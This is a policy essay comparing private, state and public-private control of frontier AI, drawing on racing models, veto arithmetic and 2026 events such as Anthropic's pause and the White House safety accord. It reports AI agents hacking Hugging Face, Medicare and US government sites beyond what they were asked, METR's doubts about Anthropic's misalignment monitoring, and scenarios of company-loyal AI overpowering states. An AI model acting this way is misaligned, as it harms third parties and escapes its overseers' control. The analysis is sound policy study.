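# Public-private control of frontier AI compared with purely private and purely state control

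## The three arrangements and how to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The organisations that train them, known as developers, include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. A system that drafts contracts and writes software may also help with cyber attacks, surveillance, weapons design or military planning, so governments care a good deal about who makes decisions about these systems.

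Under private control, companies own the systems and make the main decisions about training, release and use, subject only to the law that applies to any business. Under state control, a government owns or directly runs frontier development and makes those decisions itself. In a hybrid arrangement, companies own or run development while a government holds some decision rights over it through a contract, licence, shareholding or partnership. Hybrids range from a company that gives one ministry a say over one product to a company that needs official permission for every training run.

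### Control as a bundle of rights

"Control" lumps together several powers that different parties can hold. Researchers studying fisheries and common land had the same problem with "property". In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), Schlager and Ostrom split property into five rights: to enter a resource, take its products, manage it, exclude others, and sell or lease the powers of management and exclusion. They reserved "owner" for someone who holds all five.

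Schlager and Ostrom's cases show that people can hold some of these rights without the others. The Turkish government leases the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon to a fishers' cooperative, whose members have exclusive rights to the fish and patrol the boundary to keep intruders out, but cannot sell those powers. An Alaskan salmon fisher can sell a fishing permit but has no direct part in making the rules that come with it. For Schlager and Ostrom, the most important distinction is between exercising a right and helping to define future rights. A government agency that buys access to an AI model is roughly like the Alaskan fisher. An agency that can write the rules for using the model has much more power, even if it owns nothing.

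For frontier AI, seven rights matter most.

| Right | Private control | State control | Hybrid arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the company and its models | Shareholders | Government | Shareholders, sometimes with a state stake |
| Fund development | Investors and customers | Taxpayers | Mostly investors, plus public contracts or subsidies |
| Train new models | Company | Government, or contractors under its orders | Company, sometimes with state permission |
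| Secure the weights | Company | Government | Company, with state help or to state standards |
| Approve release | Company | Government | Company, government or both |
| Set terms of use | Company | Government | Company and government, by negotiation or rule |
| Stop training or use | Company | Government | Either party, or only one of them |

Almost all the variety is in the right-hand column, and most of the argument about hybrids is really about particular cells in it.

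The research institute RAND grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5, with SL5 able to hold against a capable foreign state. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), completed in September 2024, reported that no company then reached even SL3, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) states that reaching SL5 usually takes several years of investment and a partnership with government. The partnership can be fairly light, such as a government team that attacks a developer's defences to find weaknesses, or it can include public money for security engineering that no company would pay for on its own. Neither form gives the state any say over what the model does for its users.

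Release and terms of use are more contentious. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that the word "nationalization" hides the real issue, which is who has custody of a system, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decision. The American disputes of 2026 over military use and model release were about these rights, and no company changed hands. The essay also notes that developers run their models on computers owned by a few large cloud companies. Those companies, which a table with two actors leaves out, may also gain some practical power over release.

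### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed a model of how the United States government would gain influence over AI companies. They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who had predicted that the government would merge the leading developers into a "Manhattan Project for AI". Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely for several reasons. The industry had drawn more than $1 trillion of private funding, and several of the leading developers were part of some of the world's largest corporations. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition with the country's technical lead, and a government could probably meet its security goals with much less trouble than a takeover would cause.

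They instead expected separate measures to accumulate slowly as security worries grew, and they called this process soft nationalization. They sorted the possible measures into thirteen groups, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for instance, ranges from monitoring data to stationing officials permanently inside the company. Limits on development range from reporting rules to licences and outright bans. Shareholding measures include the "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over major decisions, and the most severe is full purchase, which is ordinary nationalization.

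In one of their invented scenarios, set in late 2029, American intelligence learns of Chinese breakthroughs in autonomous weapons. Satellite images and intercepted messages suggest that China is developing swarms of combat drones that need no human intervention. The US government responds by requiring security clearances for key AI researchers, putting its own representatives on company boards and introducing permits for advanced chips. Private shareholders still own every company at the end of the scenario, but the companies no longer decide alone whom they employ on sensitive work or what they build.

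All this is a forecast, and Cheng and Katzke say they recommend none of the measures. After discussing the model with its first readers, they concluded that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that a government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It cares about cyber operations, weapons and what reaches China, and less about consumer products. If it can get what it wants by other means, ownership adds little besides legal and political costs.

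One of those readers was unconvinced by the case against full takeover. The reader argued that the obstacles would be large only if officials saw AI as a fairly normal technology, and that a government seriously frightened of machines far more capable than people would find ways around share prices and lawsuits. Cheng and Katzke did not rule this out, but replied that officials would need several years to become that alarmed and would try many smaller measures in the meantime. The two sides mostly disagree about how fast governments change their minds, and neither had much evidence on this.

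Another complaint concerned the name, since governments inspect and license many industries that nobody calls nationalized, even softly. Cheng and Katzke largely accepted this criticism. It also weakens the forecast somewhat, because the prediction can hardly fail if every reporting rule counts as a step towards soft nationalization. The prediction is informative only if it requires the measures together to prevent a company from making one of its main decisions alone. By mid-2026 The Cairo Review described soft nationalization as already under way in the United States, though it pointed mainly to government access and influence, and much less to formal powers.

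Others use "soft nationalization" differently. In June 2026 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes nationalization in every form, applied "soft" to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. A small government stake without votes is nearly the reverse of what Cheng and Katzke meant, since it gives the state some ownership and no control. This report uses the term as they do, to mean a gradual increase in government control, through many separate measures, without a transfer of ownership.

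### Two predictions about a mixture

Supporters of public-private hybrids expect them to combine the legitimacy and security of a state with the competence and speed of private companies. Belfield makes this case unusually explicit by ranking three possible projects on seven properties. Belfield ranks a purely private project last on legitimacy, security and safety, and a purely national project last on avoiding hostile competition, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. A partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies ranks second on security, first on the other five of these properties, and last on feasibility.

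The ranking is one scholar's judgement, which Belfield offers as a contribution to an open debate. The partnership differs from a national project in including both companies and allied democracies, and most of its advantages in the ranking come from the allies. Belfield expects it to be more legitimate because several elected governments would answer for it, and less prone to misuse because it would have several decision-makers. The companies bring money, chips, talent and data. The ranking therefore supports adding governments more strongly than adding companies. Belfield places the partnership halfway between purely private and purely state control on security, although that is where having a state involved should help it most.

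Critics predict that shared control would instead combine the companies' profit motive with the state's secrecy and coercion. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, takes both predictions seriously. A limited public stake could lend some legitimacy to companies that much of the public distrusts. But a government that is shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority all at once has little credibility in any of these roles unless firm barriers separate them. Kalash warns that shared control, if done badly, would lead to opaque bargains between state and company and to the use of AI for surveillance.

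*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, describes a hypothetical case in which the three largest AI companies gather a critical mass of data and sell it to the government, which uses it to watch people. The companies have no police force, and the government may have had no practical way to collect the data itself. Each side supplies what the other lacks, as supporters of hybrids say it should, but the outcome is worse than either would have produced alone.

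A state's contribution to a hybrid depends on which rights it holds, so neither prediction can be right about all hybrids. A government that only helps guard the weights adds security and gains little power over people's lives. But the critics' description fits quite well when the government can use the model secretly and without restriction, and the company earns more as government use increases.

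### Racing, misuse and power concentration

Three questions allow a comparison across arrangements that otherwise look very different.

Racing means that rivals cut effort on safety or security to reach a capability first. Companies do it under pressure from competitors, shareholders and dwindling cash. States do it when they hope for a national advantage or fear that an enemy will get there first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists "corporate racing" among the drawbacks of lightly regulated private development and "arms race" among those of an American national project. A government takeover could thus end the contest between companies at home but intensify the one between countries. On racing, the comparison depends on whether each arrangement leaves its developers able to slow down, either because they have a comfortable lead or because they trust an agreement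 with their rivals.

Misuse here means harmful use of an AI system by its owners, its users, a government or thieves. The definition has to be this wide because narrower ones give contradictory answers. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation and low under a national project, while Belfield ranks the national project worst on misuse. They hardly disagree about the facts, but they consider different kinds of misuse. Barnett and Scher are concerned with malicious or careless people who get hold of a system and, for instance, build a biological weapon with it. A closed state project keeps such people out. Belfield is concerned with whoever runs the system using it against other people's rights, which a state is well placed to do.

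Power concentration means that a small group gains capabilities that let it escape the checks of rivals, courts and voters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how the AI systems that run a country's military might be seized by people at the companies that built them, or by people already in office in a "self-coup". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work) points out that a government can take over a company it sees becoming extremely powerful, or threaten to. But a government's own project has no such authority above it. Other countries could still exert pressure, for example by withholding parts for chip production, but that is a more dangerous check to rely on.

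Barnett and Scher reach a similar verdict in a different way. They rate the risk that a bad regime becomes permanent as medium under light regulation and high under a national project. These ratings, like Belfield's, are judgements. They are less sure than some others that having more companies spreads power widely, because AI may produce extreme inequality anyway and extortion also works against dispersed targets. Their light-regulation scenario is not purely private, since company boards are in charge but the government may impose security rules and buy AI for military use.

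### Joint veto and shared access

Hybrids divide rights between company and government in two ways. Under a joint veto, an action goes ahead only if both agree. Under shared access, each can use the system without the other's consent. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the choice between them matters.

Suppose the company and the government would each abuse a system with probability 0.1, independently of each other. If either had sole control, the chance of abuse would be 0.1. Under a joint veto, both must want the abuse, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Under shared access, only one of them needs to want it, so the chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19. With the same two parties, abuse is therefore a tenth as likely under a joint veto as under sole control, and nearly twice as likely under shared access.

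*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) works out the general case. If each of two reviewers approves a proposal with probability *p*, the proposal passes with probability *p*² when both must approve it and *p*(2 − *p*) when either approval is enough. The paper is about honest mistakes in choosing projects, but the same arithmetic applies here.

It carries over to good actions as well, and there the veto has a price. Say that each party would approve a beneficial use with probability 0.9. A joint veto lets 0.81 of such uses through and shared access lets 0.99 through. Whether the protection is worth the loss depends on the stakes. Let *a* be the share of proposals that are good, *x*₁ the gain from a good one and *x*₂ the loss from a bad one, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that one reviewer approves a good or a bad proposal. Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring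 both approvals is better when

*a* *x*₁ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) < (1 − *a*) *x*₂ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, both products of probabilities equal 0.09 and cancel out. If 99 proposals in 100 are good, the veto is worthwhile only when the harm from a bad one is more than 99 times the benefit of a good one. Ordinary customer requests will rarely meet that condition, but releasing a model that could help design a pathogen might easily meet it. A joint veto therefore makes most sense for a few grave decisions and very little sense for daily use.

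The earlier figures assume that the two parties' intentions are independent, which is generous. Suppose instead that whenever one party wants to abuse the system, the other agrees half the time. The joint veto then lets abuse through with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times the earlier figure. Under shared access, the probability of abuse falls slightly, to 0.15, because the two parties' bad intentions overlap more. If they always agreed, both rules would give 0.1 and the second party would make no difference. A company and a government could easily come to want the same thing, because they fear the same foreign rival or because a contract pays the company for what the government wants to do. The same caution applies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for privately developed AGI, in which he counts the company and its host government as two veto points.

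Requiring approval from more parties can help. Suppose three independent parties would each approve 10% of abuses and 90% of good actions. If all three must agree, 0.1% of abuses and 72.9% of good actions get through. If two of the three are enough, 2.8% of abuses and 97.2% of good actions get through, which is better than a single controller on both counts. Belfield describes a technical version of the unanimous rule, in which chips would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature.

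A joint veto gives less protection against abuse if one party can force the other to consent. If the government can always force the company to consent, the government decides alone and the chance of abuse returns to 0.1. If force works half the time, the chance is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.055. A company can also put pressure on a ministry that has come to depend on a model only that company can supply. Schlager and Ostrom describe a right as *de jure* when its holder can expect a court to uphold it. A company may hold a veto in that sense and still be unable to use it, if it would lose its chips, its licence or its largest customer by refusing.

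## Private control: rival companies that set their own rules

The American AI industry of 2025 and 2026 is the closest that frontier AI has come to purely private control. The government bought models for military use and tested some before release, but the companies still chose what to train, how fast and with what precautions. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September 2026 that Congress was deadlocked over a federal AI law and that President Trump opposed one. State legislatures were active, mostly on narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions.

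### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show why rival developers might neglect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

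A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *se* to it, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*µ*. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Cutting stops paying when gain and cost are equal, at

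*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *µ* = 2, two fully hostile teams take complete precautions. Five such teams settle on a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Things get worse when every team can see the others' capabilities. The leader then has to watch only the second team, which trails by some distance Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team must cut its own to just under *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore holds back only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival (*e* = 1) can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 without giving the rival a reason to overtake. With half the enmity, it could maintain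 0.6.

With *µ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and, less obviously, more knowledge usually raise the risk here. But adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When *µ* and *e* are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

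The American companies look most like the bottom row. They sell their AI systems, so rivals can test them. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. In the model, a small, visible lead leaves the leader little room for caution.

The percentages deserve little weight. In the model, there is one finish line and each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas real companies release a new AI model every few months and can change course after a scare. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. But it does explain how teams that would all prefer a safe outcome can still end up taking large risks, because each reduction in safety is a reasonable response to the last one.

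Events at OpenAI provide some direct evidence of the same pressure. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Some months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. This is a nearly textbook case of trading safety for speed, though it is only one episode at one company.

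### One company slows down

Anthropic then delayed training, although the model implies that delay puts a company at a disadvantage. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the second part of an essay that the company had delayed pretraining (the large first stage of training) of its next AI model by at least six weeks. In the first part, published in September, he had called for a slowdown in AI development, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

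*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that gives two main reasons for the pause: better security for the model weights, and better alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". That seems fair on those figures, since a company with a three-month lead would give up half of it.

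Anthropic made other sacrifices too. According to Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), it has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A company whose leaders care enough can therefore resist some of the pressure to race.

One developer's restraint seems to delay the field as a whole very little. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is probably so small largely because other developers carry on, and so does Anthropic's own smaller-scale research. The estimate does not cover Amodei's main aim, a better-guarded and better-aligned model at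 Anthropic, which the company may well achieve.

Amodei appears to agree that voluntary restraint is not enough, because the same essay asks for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-level access, a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors, and a general pacing of the frontier.

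### Slowing down together

Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams that trust each other could agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium. Such an agreement would be legally difficult for American companies because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back what they sell, and it makes no general exception for good motives.

On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI). They claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,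 had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The suit proves little by itself, because publicly endorsing a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to one. Altman also has a point about much of the work. Companies can probably share test methods or warn each other about a dangerous fault at little legal risk. An agreement about when to train the next model is the kind that would change the race, but it is riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A waiver would also take the industry a step away from private control, because officials would decide which talks could go ahead.

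Eleven days after the suit, the same four companies signed a joint document at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Trump also signed. The document has one page of text and one of signatures, and has been called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

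Under the accord, each company should:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
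- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Görgen notes that no public authority receives the auditors' reports, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" for violators without naming any. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but he did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

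Even people close to the accord read it differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions open.

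Although the president signed the accord, it is private control rather than a hybrid, because the government gained no decision rights from it. The companies can still train, release and stop as before. Each company picks its own auditor, which reports to the company's board. Financial auditors work in a similar way, except that a regulator can punish a company for false accounts. The accord also does little to reduce racing. A company can safely spend more time on precautions only if it knows that its rivals are doing the same, and it can't learn this from reports that only its rivals' boards see.

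A private standards body might go further. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to plan one, which is due to launch by early 2027. Altman told employees that the companies would have to create it without the government. The body's planned duties include deciding how developers should report incidents.

### Accidents, misuse and who finds out

The background to the clause about unintended hacking was a series of incidents involving AI agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident in testing. Most of these were accidents in which an agent went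 beyond what anyone had asked of it. A long list is partly a sign of openness, since a company that publishes nothing appears to have had no incidents.

The most serious lapse in disclosure concerned Australia. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August, Görgen reports, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents that omitted this one. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). OpenAI did not disclose some other breaches because it had not noticed them. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that its agents had got into websites of the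 US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the capital markets.

In the racing model, a disaster wipes out everything the team that caused it hoped to gain, so even a reckless team has some reason to be careful. These cases look worse in that respect, because the harm from the Medicare breach fell on Australians and OpenAI carried on in business. Private control relies on general law to make companies pay for the harm they cause, and nobody yet knows how well it will do so. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, brought under a Californian anti-hacking statute, in which the plaintiffs argue that an agent's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of doubt about which laws apply. If courts side with the plaintiffs,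 carelessness will become much more expensive, but lawsuits take years and developers release new models every few months.

Protection against deliberate misuse depends on each company's own filters. When Anthropic judged its filters inadequate for new models, it held those models back, but no federal law required its rivals to do the same. Someone who wants to cause harm can look for the company with the weakest filters. If each of five companies independently had, say, a 0.1 chance of letting a grave misuse through, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Spreading frontier AI among many owners makes each one less powerful, but it also creates more places where protection can fail.

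Outside review can show the public how good a company's protections are. On 20 October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

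That is a harsh assessment of a company that advertises its caution, and it is to Anthropic's credit that METR was able to make it. But some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so outsiders who read only that report would have been too reassured. METR also has no power to stop a training run, even if it publishes a bad verdict. And if the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, there is no assurance that it will stay low as they improve.

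### Could a company overpower a state?

Writing about power in June 2026, Cotra argued that as criminals and armies come to use AI, everyone else will need AI to protect themselves, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Several companies can supply that AI now, but Cotra expects this to change if AI systems take over most AI research and speed it up enormously, because a lead of the same number of months would then mean a much larger lead in capability.

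Suppose a company reaches the point where AI makes research ten times faster three months before its nearest rival does. By the time the rival gets there, the company has made thirty months' worth of ordinary progress beyond that point. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the gap would be six months' worth, which a rival or a government could probably tolerate.

In the extreme case, Cotra writes, no other AI could defend people against the leading company's. Even if its AI worked as intended, the company could sell the system to the police and the army while training it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, or it could keep its best system to itself and use it to design weapons that threaten even the US military.

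Cotra acknowledges how much the argument depends on the speed of the change. The argument also requires the lead to last, but staff changing jobs, rivals imitating the leader, or thieves stealing weights could shorten it. Belfield found that in 2024 no developer could reliably keep out criminal gangs, which suggests that theft is quite possible, though a stolen model creates dangers of its own.

The most questionable assumption is that the state does nothing in the meantime. A developer needs chips, electricity and data centres, all of which are on some government's territory, and weapons have to be made in factories. Forethought observed that a government can take over a company it sees becoming extremely powerful. One commenter on Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalization was a much more likely outcome, with the executive branch shaping what the models are trained to value,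 but did not find that prospect comforting.

But the government would need warning, and private control is weakest at providing it. Officials get no reports under the White House accord, and pre-release tests don't cover a model that a company never intends to release. OpenAI itself did not notice some of what its agents had done. Insiders might raise the alarm, as OpenAI's employees did over testing, but there will be fewer of them as AI takes over more of the work. Cotra's scenario is far from certain, but a purely private system has few ways to rule it out.

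Cotra acknowledges that keeping several companies level would help, but it would also make the race closer and leave less time for safety. Cotra instead favours two rules. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop an executive from secretly changing this. A third party would have to verify compliance with both.

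Under the first rule, a company in Anthropic's position could not use a model for its own research if its filters were too weak for the model to go on sale. This would slow the leader down at the most dangerous moment, but it could also tempt a company to sell before the filters were ready. The second rule leaves the choice of models and markets to the company. However, it requires a verifier who can inspect training in detail, and METR's experience suggests that nobody can yet do this with much confidence.

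### What competition is good for

The first argument for private control is that competition protects access to frontier AI. Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable", so a customer who dislikes one company's prices or rules can switch to another, and no single executive decides who may use frontier AI. But this also makes a company's refusals less effective, because a customer turned away on safety grounds can switch too.

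Sources other than rival companies exposed most of the faults that came to light in 2026, although defenders of private control also expect rivals to expose one another's. An independent laboratory found the intrusions into government websites, employees' emails reached a newspaper, and METR criticised Anthropic's report. Rivals have a motive to look for faults, but three of them had similar incidents of their own to explain. They disclosed these within a few months of each other, and one company's openness may have made it harder for the others to stay silent. Private control does at least leave researchers, reporters and plaintiffs free to investigate, which matters a lot when companies are slow to disclose problems.

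Huang offered a third defence at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned." If customers pay for safety, a cautious company loses less ground in the race. A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the extra business that safety brings in makes up for half the speed a team loses to it, the team's score becomes *c* − 0.5*s*, which is equivalent to doubling *µ*. For five fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 45%, which is still alarmingly high.

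It is uncertain whether customers reward safety that much. Basu reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so its reputation for caution has evidently not deterred investors. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. But customers can reward only the safety they can recognise. They can tell within minutes whether a chatbot is useful, while specialists with privileged access to Anthropic's evidence could not settle whether its methods would catch a dangerous model. Companies will therefore find it easier to compete on safety that customers notice, such as reliable answers and few embarrassing failures, than on preventing a rare catastrophe.

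Rivalry between companies is also less likely to lead to war than rivalry between states. EA Forum's *AI race* points out that a race between national governments could make the world less stable and a war between great powers more likely. Companies that lose a race lose customers and investors, but they don't have armies they could use in response.

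## State control: one government-led project

No government has publicly acknowledged running a frontier AI project, so state control of frontier AI is still a proposal. Its supporters usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Some officials also like the comparison, including Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026).

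### What the state would take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known version in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. By December 2026 nothing of the kind had happened, although his deadline had not passed.

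Private companies would still take part in Aschenbrenner's Project. He wrote that it need not be literal nationalization, and expected something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud providers, AI developers and the government. In a footnote, he called this "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since private companies make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. Once the most dangerous period was over, the companies could sell civilian applications, much as Boeing used technology from its bombers to build the 707 airliner.

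The Project counts as state control, even if shareholders keep their shares, because the government would take the most important decisions away from the companies. A government chain of command would decide, for example, whether to delay a training run by three months, and the state would reserve military uses for itself. Aschenbrenner argued that no chief executive should have sole command of what may become the world's most powerful weapon, and that a start-up cannot withstand Chinese espionage. He was not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thought the alternative was worse. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

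A few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX Rating" for the goods these companies need, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

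The commission's recommendation does not specify who would decide to train, release or stop a model. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), said that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, but he did not specify who would make those decisions either. The proposal could therefore lead to state control or only to a very large subsidy. When Axios asked about losing control of AI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" but preferred that the US government have the capability rather than China's.

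The calls for public ownership in 2026 came mostly from the left and had other aims. The journalist Spencer Ackerman considers AI a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs, and wants the state to take it from them. Some readers mistook his first column on the subject for a plea to bail the companies out, so he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half the stock of the big AI companies.

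American law would make outright seizure difficult. Ackerman's preferred tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's in the name of national security. But he acknowledged the act's limits in an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and a year later Congress declined to renew the part of the act that allowed the president to requisition property. Ackerman hopes instead to take advantage when failing AI companies ask for public money.

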